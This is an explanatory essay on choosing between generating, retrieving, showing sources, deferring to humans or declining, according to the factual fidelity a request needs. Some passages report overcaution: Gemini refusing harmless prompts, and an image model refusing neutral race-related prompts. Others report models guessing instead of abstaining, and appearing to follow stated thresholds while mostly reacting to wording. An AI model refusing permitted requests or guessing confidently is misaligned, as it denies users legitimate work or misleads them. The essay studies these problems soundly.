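# Routing requests between generation, retrieval and human review according to the factual fidelity they need

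## What the router chooses between

A generative AI system produces text or pictures on request. It usually responds to every request by generating something, but it could also look up a source, show that source unchanged, pass the request to a person, or decline. Routing means choosing among these actions, and the router is the component that chooses. The choice matters most when an output has to match something in the real world. A request's fidelity requirement is how much has to match and how closely, which depends on what the requester wants the output for. Ignoring this requirement can be embarrassing. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people because of historical inaccuracies.

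How much factual fidelity an image needs depends on the request. If a user asks for a dragon in the style of Van Gogh, there is no real dragon to misrepresent, but the generator can still get Van Gogh's brushwork wrong. If a news editor asks for a portrait of a named, living mayor to run beside an article, the picture has to show that mayor's face. A picture of last week's flood in a named town has to match what happened in particular streets on a particular day. If a magazine asks for a satirical cartoon of a president, readers must be able to recognise the president, but almost everything else in the drawing can be false.

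### Generating from the weights alone

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Facts that recur in that text leave a trace in the weights, so the model can reproduce them with no source at hand. This is parametric knowledge. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a small demonstration. They had BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, write a quiz clue and supplied the opening words "The Sun". BART completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises* without any document to copy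 from. (The clue was useless, since it described the book as a novel by the author of *The Sun Also Rises*.)

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The result depends on the network's weights, the prompt and the random starting noise.

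The knowledge in a model's weights stops at a cutoff date. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the cutoff is December 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. For Google's Nano Banana 2 it is January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*. Neither model's weights contain information about later events, such as a flood last week. A model asked to draw that flood without any other source can only produce a generic flood in plausible streets.

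Rarity is the other limit. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, collected 31,537 entities, including people, characters and objects, from requests to image generators, and 93.1% of them appeared in only one prompt. On the benchmark they built from such requests, the best open generators scored between 21 and 28 out of 100. Even a dragon can be too rare. One of their test prompts asks for a traditional Oaxacan *alebrije* dragon, which has colour conventions that a generic dragon will miss. The mayor of a small town is probably harder still. Wang and colleagues also point out that developers train image generators always to produce an image, so a generator has no way to signal that it lacks the knowledge, and the editor gets a convincing portrait that may not show the mayor.

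### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means finding existing documents or images in a collection or on the web. Lewis and colleagues combined it with generation and named the result retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and had a neural network turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar matters close together. For each question, a retriever selects the five or ten passages whose vectors fit it best. The system joins each passage to the question, and the generator computes how probable an answer is in the light of the two together. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

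p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the selected passages *z*. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage.

Retrieval made the output more accurate. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. An operator can also update a RAG system without retraining it, by replacing the collection it searches. But the model still draws on its weights. On a standard set of questions, the system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. These answers improve accuracy, but they make it harder to treat the output as a report of its sources, because readers can't tell from the text whether a sentence came from the weights or from Wikipedia.

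Image products now work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the "thinking" mode uses live web data to make a picture. Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, describes a search for web images that the model uses as visual context. Developers cannot use it to search for people, so it would help with the flooded town but not with the mayor. However, Wang and colleagues found that searching for every prompt made a substantial share of pictures worse, because the open generators they tested treated all reference material as authoritative, including the irrelevant parts.

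### Declining and deferring

Abstention means giving no answer, or saying that the system does not know. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, gives three grounds for it: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is too likely to be wrong, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. The survey classes quietly changing the question into an easier one as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention.

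For pictures, the definition needs a second condition. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model both to say the request is impossible and to produce no image, not even an unchanged copy of the original. The researchers tested eight models on pairs of editing requests, one possible and one impossible, such as drying out the third pond from the left in a picture with one pond. The strongest editor completed 68.4% of the possible edits but refused only 0.4% of the impossible ones, even though the scoring gave credit for a refusal in words followed by an image. A model the researchers then trained on such pairs refused 93.0% of impossible requests and wrongly refused 0.8% of possible ones. Developers can therefore teach an image model to decline, at least when a careful look at the input reveals the problem. A request for a "portrait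 of the mayor" doesn't reveal whether the model has learned the mayor's face.

Commercial generators do decline requests, mostly on the third of Wen's grounds, human values. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes policy checks that refuse a request before generation and a monitor that can block the finished image. These look for content such as violence, sexual material or compromising pictures of real people, but do not check whether a harmless picture is accurate. The topic alone seems to trigger some refusals. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in image generators, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race, including prompts the researchers had labelled neutral. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Because the rates differ so much on the same test, a refusal is better evidence of the company's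 policy than of what its model could have drawn correctly.

Deferral passes the request to another decision-maker. Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025) distinguishes deferral to another model from deferral to a human expert. The expert costs money, can handle only a limited number of cases and makes mistakes that the system's designers cannot remove by training. But the expert may have information the model lacks; for example, a picture editor who is unsure about the mayor can telephone the town hall.

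### Five actions

A router concerned with fidelity can therefore do five things with a request:

1. Generate freely, from parametric knowledge alone. This will usually do for the Van Gogh dragon.
2. Generate from retrieved material, which is RAG. The president's cartoonist might work this way, with photographs as a guide to the likeness.
3. Show the retrieved source itself, such as a press photograph of the flood, with its credit and date.
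4. Hand the request to a human, who may find a picture, approve one or commission one.
5. Decline, and preferably say why.

Deferral to a stronger model is not a sixth action, since somebody still has to decide which of the five that model should take.

Generating from a source and showing the source are easy to confuse because both begin with the same search. If the search finds a photograph of the town's high street under water, the system can display it or give it to a generator as a reference and return a new picture. The new picture may have the right shop fronts and roughly the right depth of water, but it may also have a stranded car that was never there, and a reader can't tell which details are real. Even with a good reference, the new picture is an illustration of the flood. World Press Photo, which runs an annual photojournalism contest, based the distinction on how an image is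 made when it explained its 2023 position on AI. It said that a photograph captures light on a sensor or film and "is a record of a physical moment", so generative tools cannot make one.

News metadata makes the same distinction. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a standard set of labels for the origin of images, has separate labels for media captured from real life with a camera, media edited with generative AI and media created with it. A flood scene generated from a reference photograph could carry one of the generative labels but never the camera label. Google's terms also make the distinction by requiring developers who use its image search to link to the page that holds the source image, whether or not they display that image.

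Some uses require real material rather than generated material. In 2023 the Associated Press, a news agency, decided that its journalists should not use AI-generated photos, video or audio unless the altered material is itself the subject of the story (Fortune, 2023). Under that rule, a generated portrait of a mayor can't be published with an ordinary article, even if retrieved material guided its generation. The router has to show a real photograph, pass the request to a person or decline it.

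Showing the source can also go wrong, because the photograph may be genuine but show a different flood. World Press Photo acknowledges that people stage events and that captions can mislead, and the Associated Press asks its journalists to try to identify where content originally came from and to run a reverse image search. When a router shows a source, someone has to check the picture's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was changed, rather than its accuracy. Provenance is often easier to check.

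### Routing for price or speed

Engineers also use "routing" for a different problem, saving money or time. For example, Xin, Li and colleagues presented RouteT2I in *Adaptive Routing of Text-to-Image Generation Requests* at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. It decides whether to send a prompt to a small image model on the user's device or a large, expensive one in the cloud. Before either model runs, RouteT2I predicts how their pictures would compare on ten measures of quality, and it uses the cloud only if the expected improvement is large enough. When it sent half the prompts to each model, it kept 83.97% of the quality gain from using the cloud model for every prompt, compared with 40% for random assignment.

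The ten measures include sharpness, colour, layout and realism. Xin and colleagues score each one by comparing how well the picture matches a favourable phrase, such as "High definition photo", with how well it matches the opposite phrase. None of these scores reflects factual accuracy, so a crisp, well-composed picture of the wrong town under water would do very well, including on realism. The researchers also observe that the large model's advantage grows with the number of nouns in the prompt. By that rule of thumb, a cat on a television stand behind a skull-shaped mug is hard and a portrait of a mayor is easy, but for factual fidelity the portrait is harder. Whichever model RouteT2I selects, the action is free generation.

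### Three research traditions

The methods for a fidelity router come mainly from research on selective prediction, learning to defer and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Selective prediction deals with when to withhold an answer. In the notation of Ruggieri and Pugnana, a selective predictor is a pair (*f*, *g*), in which *f* produces an answer and *g* releases it only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests answered, and selective risk, in its simplest form, is the error rate among those answers. A system that receives 1,000 requests, answers 800 and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. With a useful confidence score, a higher threshold lowers both. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when declining to answer is better than risking an error. In learning to defer, *g* chooses between the model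 and a human expert. Training counts the expert's errors and fee as well as the model's errors, so a hard request can stay with the model if the expert would probably do worse. RAG research deals with what to look up and how to use it. Each line of research covers only part of the router's choice. Selective prediction either gives an answer or withholds it, learning to defer chooses between a model and a person, and the original RAG system retrieved passages for every question.

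## Judging how much factual fidelity a request needs

A router has to determine what would make the output wrong before it can choose an action. Its first component takes the request and its context, such as earlier messages, uploaded files and the application the user is working in, and produces a list of claims that must be true, each with a tolerance for how far the output can stray. For the news editor's portrait, the main entry is the mayor's face, and the tolerance is small.

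This list is the request's fidelity requirement, and it depends on how the output will be used. If the mayor's staff want the same portrait for a birthday card, a slightly inaccurate nose won't matter.

### What the prompt leaves out

Users rarely write such a list themselves. Someone who asks for a picture of an ethanol molecule doesn't usually add that it has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the list and uses it to check pictures. A language model proposes facts from the prompt, and a second model describes what a reference image shows. A third step compares the two, adds missing facts and removes any that nobody could check by looking. It also removes illustrators' conventions, such as colouring the oxygen in a water molecule red, but keeps facts such as the molecule's two hydrogen atoms. Small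 changes in wording alter the list. Adding "in 1890" to "the Statue of Liberty" calls for a copper-brown statue, because the green patina had not yet formed.

FAGER turns each fact into a yes-or-no question about the finished picture. In a test on five sets of prompts, it scored a real image at least as high as a generated one in 73% to 97% of pairs. VQAScore, which measures only how well a picture matches the prompt, did so in 37% to 53%. The list of facts therefore captures something that the prompt alone does not. However, FAGER does not take into account what the picture is for. It accepts any image that scores above 95 out of 100, whether for a chemistry textbook or a party invitation, although Lim and colleagues suggest that operators could adjust the threshold to the application.

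The gap between the two scores also shows that an output can match its prompt without being true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "factuality" for errors that conflict with real-world knowledge and "faithfulness" for departures from the prompt or the supplied context. A picture of brown water between two rows of shops is faithful to the prompt "last week's flood in the high street" even if none of the shops match the real ones. A cartoon of the president in a paper boat can also be faithful and false, but its falsehood is intentional. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, excludes artistic and creative fiction from its definition of fabricated facts. Anyone applying that definition must therefore know what kind of text they have before calling an invention an error.

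The fidelity a request needs doesn't depend on the model's training data. A generator's training data probably includes thousands of photographs of the president and none of the mayor, but a newspaper needs an accurate likeness of both. If the developer switches to a generator trained on photographs of the mayor, the risk of a wrong face falls, but the requirement stays the same.

### The satirical cartoon, claim by claim

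Suppose a magazine wants the president steering a paper boat into a storm, on the day after the legislature rejects the budget. Readers could take several claims from the drawing:

| Claim | Must it be true? | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| This figure is the president | Yes | Wide: the artist can exaggerate any feature if readers still recognise the person |
| The legislature rejected the budget | Yes | Narrow: the joke depends on it |
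| The president steered a paper boat into a storm | No | The scene is meant to be false |
| The president said the words in the speech bubble | Usually not | Narrow if the line could pass for a real quotation |
| This is satire | Yes | Narrow: readers must be able to tell |

A political cartoon's scene should be invented, but its premise should be true. A cartoon about a legislature failing to pass a budget misinforms readers if the budget passed, even when the scene is obviously absurd.

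The last row concerns how readers will interpret the picture. Nobody will mistake the paper boat for a real scene, but a cartoon of the president asleep at a summit could pass for a news photograph if the generator renders it realistically. The router can reduce that risk by asking for a drawn style and keeping a caption with the image.

A single accuracy score can't express this list. If the router gives the cartoon a high score because it shows a real president, it may fetch a press photograph, which the magazine can't use. If it gives the cartoon a low score because the scene is imaginary, it may let through a stranger's face or a realistic fake.

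### A score and a threshold

Even so, a single score is easy to use, and Google once offered one for a related purpose. In October 2024 it let developers connect its Gemini models to Google Search, at $35 per 1,000 requests that used the search. *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) explained that not every query needs a search and that unnecessary searches add cost and delay. A setting called dynamic retrieval gave each prompt a prediction score between 0 and 1, and the system searched only if the score reached a threshold, which the developer could set.

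Google's documentation gives five example scores and a default threshold of 0.3. Google Cloud's documentation for the same feature on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, has the same scores but a default of 0.7. The defaults lead to different decisions on two of the five prompts:

| Prompt | Score | Search at 0.3? | Search at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | No | No |
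| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Explain Agent Builder (a Google product) and its billing | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| Name the winner of the latest Formula 1 grand prix | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

At 0.3 the toy question triggers a search, although Google's own comment beside the example is that the answer doesn't need one.

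The score predicts whether up-to-date information from the web would improve the answer. In the grand prix example, this is close to the need for accuracy, but the two can differ. A textbook author who asks for the year of a nineteenth-century treaty needs the right year, even though the answer hasn't changed recently. A search would improve a limerick about today's weather, but an error there would matter little. Google advised developers to collect typical queries, sort them by score and pick a threshold that suited their business. The score took no account of the stakes, so developers could allow for them only through a single threshold for the whole application.

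In Gemini 2.0, Google replaced dynamic retrieval with a search tool. According to Google's current documentation, the model determines from the prompt whether a search can improve the answer. Developers can see which searches the model ran. But in a thread on Google's developer forum, *googleSearchRetrieval on gemini 2 flash*, one developer noticed that they could no longer set the threshold to zero to force a search every time, which was the useful setting for a newsroom.

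### Sorting requests by purpose

Another approach is to classify what people want pictures for. In *The Infinite Index*, Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues (2023) treated an image generator as a search engine that never runs out of results, since every prompt returns a picture. They took seven reasons for seeking images from an earlier review of 69 papers and judged that generation could serve six of them: entertainment, illustration, aesthetic appreciation, catching attention, inspiration and social interaction. The seventh was knowledge construction, which includes learning and passing on information. They argued that generated images are unsuitable for this because the images "are not tied to real world knowledge".

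This would make a simple routing rule, but Deckers and colleagues argued for it in one sentence and did not test it. Their case study followed one game designer making artwork for a fantasy card game. The categories are also a poor guide to how much fidelity a request needs. Illustration includes study material, where a wrong diagram does harm, while knowledge construction includes brainstorming, where accuracy hardly matters.

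Their reason for ruling out generation has also weakened, because generators can now use web searches and have more factual knowledge. On fact lists written by FAGER, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 91 out of 100 for science and 88 for history, while FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, scored 67 and 75. Nano Banana Pro's remaining errors could still spoil a diagram that a student learns from, so a request for study material should raise the fidelity requirement, but it no longer rules out generation.

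People already use generators this way. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's image models in early 2026. They found groups of requests for organic chemistry structures, medical illustrations and repair guides, as well as for cartoons and celebrity pictures. To protect privacy, no person read the prompts, and a language model sorted the conversations into five categories of purpose, such as marketing or education.

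Requests can therefore be sorted coarsely by purpose at scale, but the accuracy of this sorting is unknown because the same privacy protection kept the researchers from checking the labels by hand. They also removed conversations whose purpose was unclear, whereas a router has to handle every request. Even in the remaining conversations, the model often couldn't tell who was asking. For pictures of products, the model identified no work role in almost nine cases out of ten. Overall accuracy would also reveal little about how well a classifier handles satire, because explicit requests for humour, absurdity or satire made up at most 2.6% of conversations in any country the researchers listed. A classifier could misjudge every satirical cartoon and still look accurate overall.

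The router could ask the user what the output is for. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over what the user may want, chooses a question that should reduce the uncertainty, updates the distribution after the answer and repeats. Its questions concern visual features, so it might establish that the user wants the mayor in watercolour but not that the picture is for a front page. The same method could cover use, and a question such as "Will this appear as news?" would settle most of the requirement for the mayor's portrait. Since questions take up the user's time, the router should ask only when the possible answers lead to different actions. It need not ask whether the dragon is for a T-shirt or a bedroom wall, because it would handle both requests the same way.

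Users could also state in the prompt how much factual fidelity they need, though those who know to do this probably need the router's help least. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) rates prompts from 1 to 10 on how clearly they balance creativity with factual accuracy, including when each should take priority.

### One policy for every request

Gemini's image generation failure in February 2024 shows what can happen when a developer applies one policy without judging what each request needs. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range",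 and the results included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts as sensitive.

A picture of an unnamed dog walker can show someone of any ethnicity without being inaccurate, but a picture of Nazi soldiers has to match the historical record. Google's tuning did not distinguish between the two requests. Raghavan explains the failure but gives no figures on how common it was. He also recommended Google Search for current events and evolving news, which left users to route those requests themselves. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024).

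Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured a similar effect in two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They compiled 756 entries, each naming a historical event, a group of participants and the races or genders actually involved. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the groups from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked each generator for the faces of representative people from each group, with and without a diversity instruction. One of the two instructions they tried added "from diverse gender / racial groups". A classifier labelled the faces, and the researchers compared these labels with the historical record.

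Accuracy here is the share of all possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. For race, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.6% with one diversity instruction and 56.4% with the other. Stable Diffusion's fell from 63.7% to 58.6% and 60.8%. Both generators made many mistakes even without these instructions.

Wan and colleagues' headline figures are a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11.03% fall in accuracy. The first figure equals the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3 alone, and it is so large because the divergence for gender rose from only 5.22% to about 21%. The published results for gender also contain four identical scores for the two generators under one instruction, which looks like a copying error. The results for race are safer evidence and show a smaller effect.

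As a remedy, the researchers had a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and add the relevant facts to the prompt, while keeping the diversity instruction. DALL-E 3's accuracy for race rose to 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than without any diversity instruction. Telling a language model to think step by step, without supplying facts, gave only 64.8% and 62.9%. The comparison favours the Wikipedia method somewhat, because the researchers built the answer key with the same kind of search. Still, it suggests that a diversity policy need not reduce accuracy if the system first checks the historical facts. The test contains only historical groups, so it doesn't measure the instruction's effect on requests for a generic doctor or nurse, where there is no such fact to contradict.

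### When the purpose is missing or changes

A check of the facts would have helped with the Vikings because the prompt names them, but prompts often don't state what a picture is for. "A portrait of the mayor, smiling" could be for a newspaper, a campaign leaflet or a birthday card. The user's revisions to the prompt may not help much. Deckers and colleagues distinguish users who have an exact picture in mind from users who are exploring, and observe that the two look almost the same in a log because both start with a general prompt and add detail. Tucker-Ray and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which someone uploads a picture of their dog and one of a world leader and writes "make this look like this". Even a router that can analyse both pictures cannot determine whether the result is for a family chat or a political campaign.

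The setting where a tool is used can help determine how much factual fidelity a request needs. A newspaper that runs its own image tool can configure the router to assume publication, and a greeting-card company can configure it to assume the opposite. A general chatbot serves both kinds of user, so its operator has no such default.

Even a correct estimate can go out of date. The birthday portrait of the mayor may turn up on a local news site a month later, and the cartoon may lose its caption when someone crops and reposts it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't see whether people shared their pictures outside Gemini, and a router has even less information because it decides before the picture exists. If it assumed the most demanding plausible use, it would treat every birthday card as a press photograph. A less restrictive precaution is to choose features that survive reuse, such as a drawn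 style, which remains after the caption is cropped out. How much precaution an unlikely use deserves depends on how much harm a false picture would do there.

### Labelled data

To train or test an estimator of fidelity needs, a developer would want requests labelled with what must be true for a stated use. No public dataset appears to include such labels. GILL, an early model that either retrieves or generates a picture, was trained on labels showing which picture better suited a prompt. Wang and colleagues label what is probably outside a generator's knowledge.

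The closest thing is a set of tags for text prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) looked for difficult prompts in a pool of 200,000 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had the language model GPT-4-Turbo tag prompts for seven qualities, including whether the answer needs a high degree of technical accuracy and whether it needs creativity. A prompt can have both of these tags, as the satirical cartoon would. The estimated cost for the whole pool was $500. On 200 sampled prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's tags agreed with the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time.

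That figure measures agreement among models, which could share the same misjudgements, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Each tag also applies to a whole prompt, so it can't separate the president's face from the paper boat. A dataset for the router would need to pair the same prompt with several uses. For example, the mayor's portrait would appear once for a front page and once for a birthday card, each with a different list of required facts.

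## Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of deferring

No output is certain to be right, so a router also needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. The usual rule comes from work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered whether such a machine should name a badly printed letter and risk an error, or reject it. The designer assigned a cost to each outcome in advance, and the best machine had the lowest expected cost.

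### Chow's rule

Suppose a system's answer is right with probability *p*. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs *L*, and abstaining costs *d*. If the system answers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. It should therefore answer only if

(1 − *p*)*L* < *d*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *d*/*L*.

If a wrong portrait is 20 times as bad as no portrait, the system must be more than 95% sure that a portrait is right before producing it. It should always produce a portrait if a wrong one is no worse than none.

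The same rule applies to exams that deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Compared with a right answer, an abstention scores 1 point less and a wrong answer scores *k* + 1 points less, so this is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 and *L* = *k* + 1.

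### Risk and coverage

The threshold determines coverage, which is the share of requests answered, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. If some errors cost more than others, selective risk is instead the average cost of errors per answer.

In this invented example, 1,000 requests fall into five groups of 200, with *p* = 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60. The last column gives the total cost of errors and abstentions when *L* = 15 and *d* = 1.

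| Lowest *p* answered | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 20% | 1.0% | 830 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% | 720 |
| 0.94 | 600 | 20 | 60% | 3.3% | 700 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% | 800 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% | 1,800 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A better confidence score concentrates the errors among the lowest-confidence requests, which the system answers only at high coverage. This lowers the curve, so researchers often compare scores by the area under it.

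The total cost is lowest at 60% coverage. Chow's rule gives the same result, since the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. The step up to 80% coverage adds 200 requests, and 10% of the answers to them are wrong. Answering them adds 300 in error costs and saves 200 in abstention costs. An operator who looked only at selective risk could miss this, because the error rate across all answered requests at 80% coverage is 5%, which is below the 6.7% error probability that the rule allows.

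Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) acknowledge in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that operators often can't state *L* and *d* in the same units, and they describe two alternatives. An operator can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many requests as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, and sometimes has to choose at random for requests exactly at the threshold.

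These alternatives still imply a judgment about how much worse an error is than an abstention. Suppose the operator in the example sets a maximum risk of 5%, and the system therefore answers 80% of requests. It answers requests with a 10% chance of error and abstains on those with a 40% chance. Under Chow's rule, that makes sense only if an error is between 2.5 and 10 times as bad as an abstention.

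### Choosing among several actions

The same comparison works with more than two choices. Each action has a fee, which covers money, delay and effort, and a probability *q* of an error. The router picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the fee plus *qL*.

In another invented example, generating costs nothing but gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Retrieving first costs 0.5 and is wrong 3% of the time, while human review costs 5 and is wrong 1% of the time. Declining costs 10 and cannot produce a false output.

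| *L* | Generate | Retrieve first | Human | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 5.01 | 10 | Generate |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 5.20 | 10 | Retrieve first |
| 400 | 40.00 | 12.50 | 9.00 | 10 | Human |
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 30.50 | 15.00 | 10 | Decline |

Generating and retrieving cost the same when 0.10*L* = 0.5 + 0.03*L*, which gives *L* ≈ 7. Retrieving and human review cost the same when 0.5 + 0.03*L* = 5 + 0.01*L*, which gives *L* = 225. Human review and declining cost the same when 5 + 0.01*L* = 10, which gives *L* = 500. If no human were available, the router would switch from retrieving to declining at *L* ≈ 317.

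The fidelity requirement affects the routing decision through *L*, the loss from an error. Suppose the mayor's staff want a portrait for a birthday card, and a news editor sends the same prompt for a front page. If a wrong face causes a loss of 5 on the card and 300 on the front page, the router generates the card portrait and sends the editor's request to a human, even though the generator is equally likely to get the face wrong in both cases. A strict requirement can also raise *q*, the probability of an error, because a slightly inaccurate nose counts as an error on the front page but not on the card.

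Suppose a request makes several claims, and claim *i* is false with probability *qᵢ* and causes a loss *Lᵢ* if it is false. The expected loss is then Σ *qᵢLᵢ*, provided that the losses simply add up. In the cartoon of the president in a paper boat, the boat is certain to be false, but its *L* is 0, so it adds nothing. Most of the expected loss would come from a wrong premise about the budget or from a drawing that readers mistake for a photograph.

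Error probabilities also differ between requests. If the generator gets a small-town mayor wrong 60% of the time, retrieval is the better choice once *L* exceeds 0.9, even for the birthday card. The loss from declining varies too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each input has its own rejection cost. A newsroom on deadline may lose more from a refusal than someone planning a party.

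The router doesn't need exact values for all these probabilities. At *L* = 20, retrieving costs 1.10, so the router only has to determine whether the generator's chance of error is above 5.5%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) similarly notes that under Chow's original rule with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

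An operator could try stating the costs in the prompt and letting a language model apply the rule, which would avoid the calculation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed this for tests of factual knowledge. Most such tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalty *k* is then 0, so a model always does best by guessing.

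The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions set the threshold at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by abstaining on every question.

The experiment also showed why developers may be slow to fix this. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 when errors carried a stated penalty of 1.

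Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues more broadly against giving abstention no credit, based on three findings by other researchers. Training models to reason made them more likely to call tools they did not have. When a system flagged sensitive passages for rewriting, small models cut so much text that the result was useless. Finally, a system that always answers, and reasons consistently when someone rewords a problem, provably makes infinitely many errors on some classes of problem. Ravikumar argues that all three findings call for calibrated abstention, in which the model abstains based on a confidence that matches how often it is right. Benchmarks should therefore score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and report the results at a range of penalties.

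The three findings are only loosely related. Ravikumar accepts that they have different causes and does not apply the theorem directly to current models. But the argument about scoring doesn't depend on these findings. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only about a quarter of the questions. All eight models scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

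Newer models do better at a penalty of one point. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, on a scale from −100 to 100. The best score in the paper that introduced it was 4.8. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score about −5. A good score at one penalty therefore doesn't carry over to a higher penalty unless the model also refuses more often.

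Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models do become more cautious. The main experiment used four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, which made twelve versions. The prompt gave a threshold *t* and explained that an abstention would earn *t*, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These were the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

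| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The model was mostly responding to the wording, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that it was obeying a strict threshold.

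The rates in the right-hand column could be flat because the models assign nearly all their answers a less than 50% chance of being right, which would justify abstaining at all three thresholds. Moon therefore also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in its answers stays fixed, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models did this on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version.

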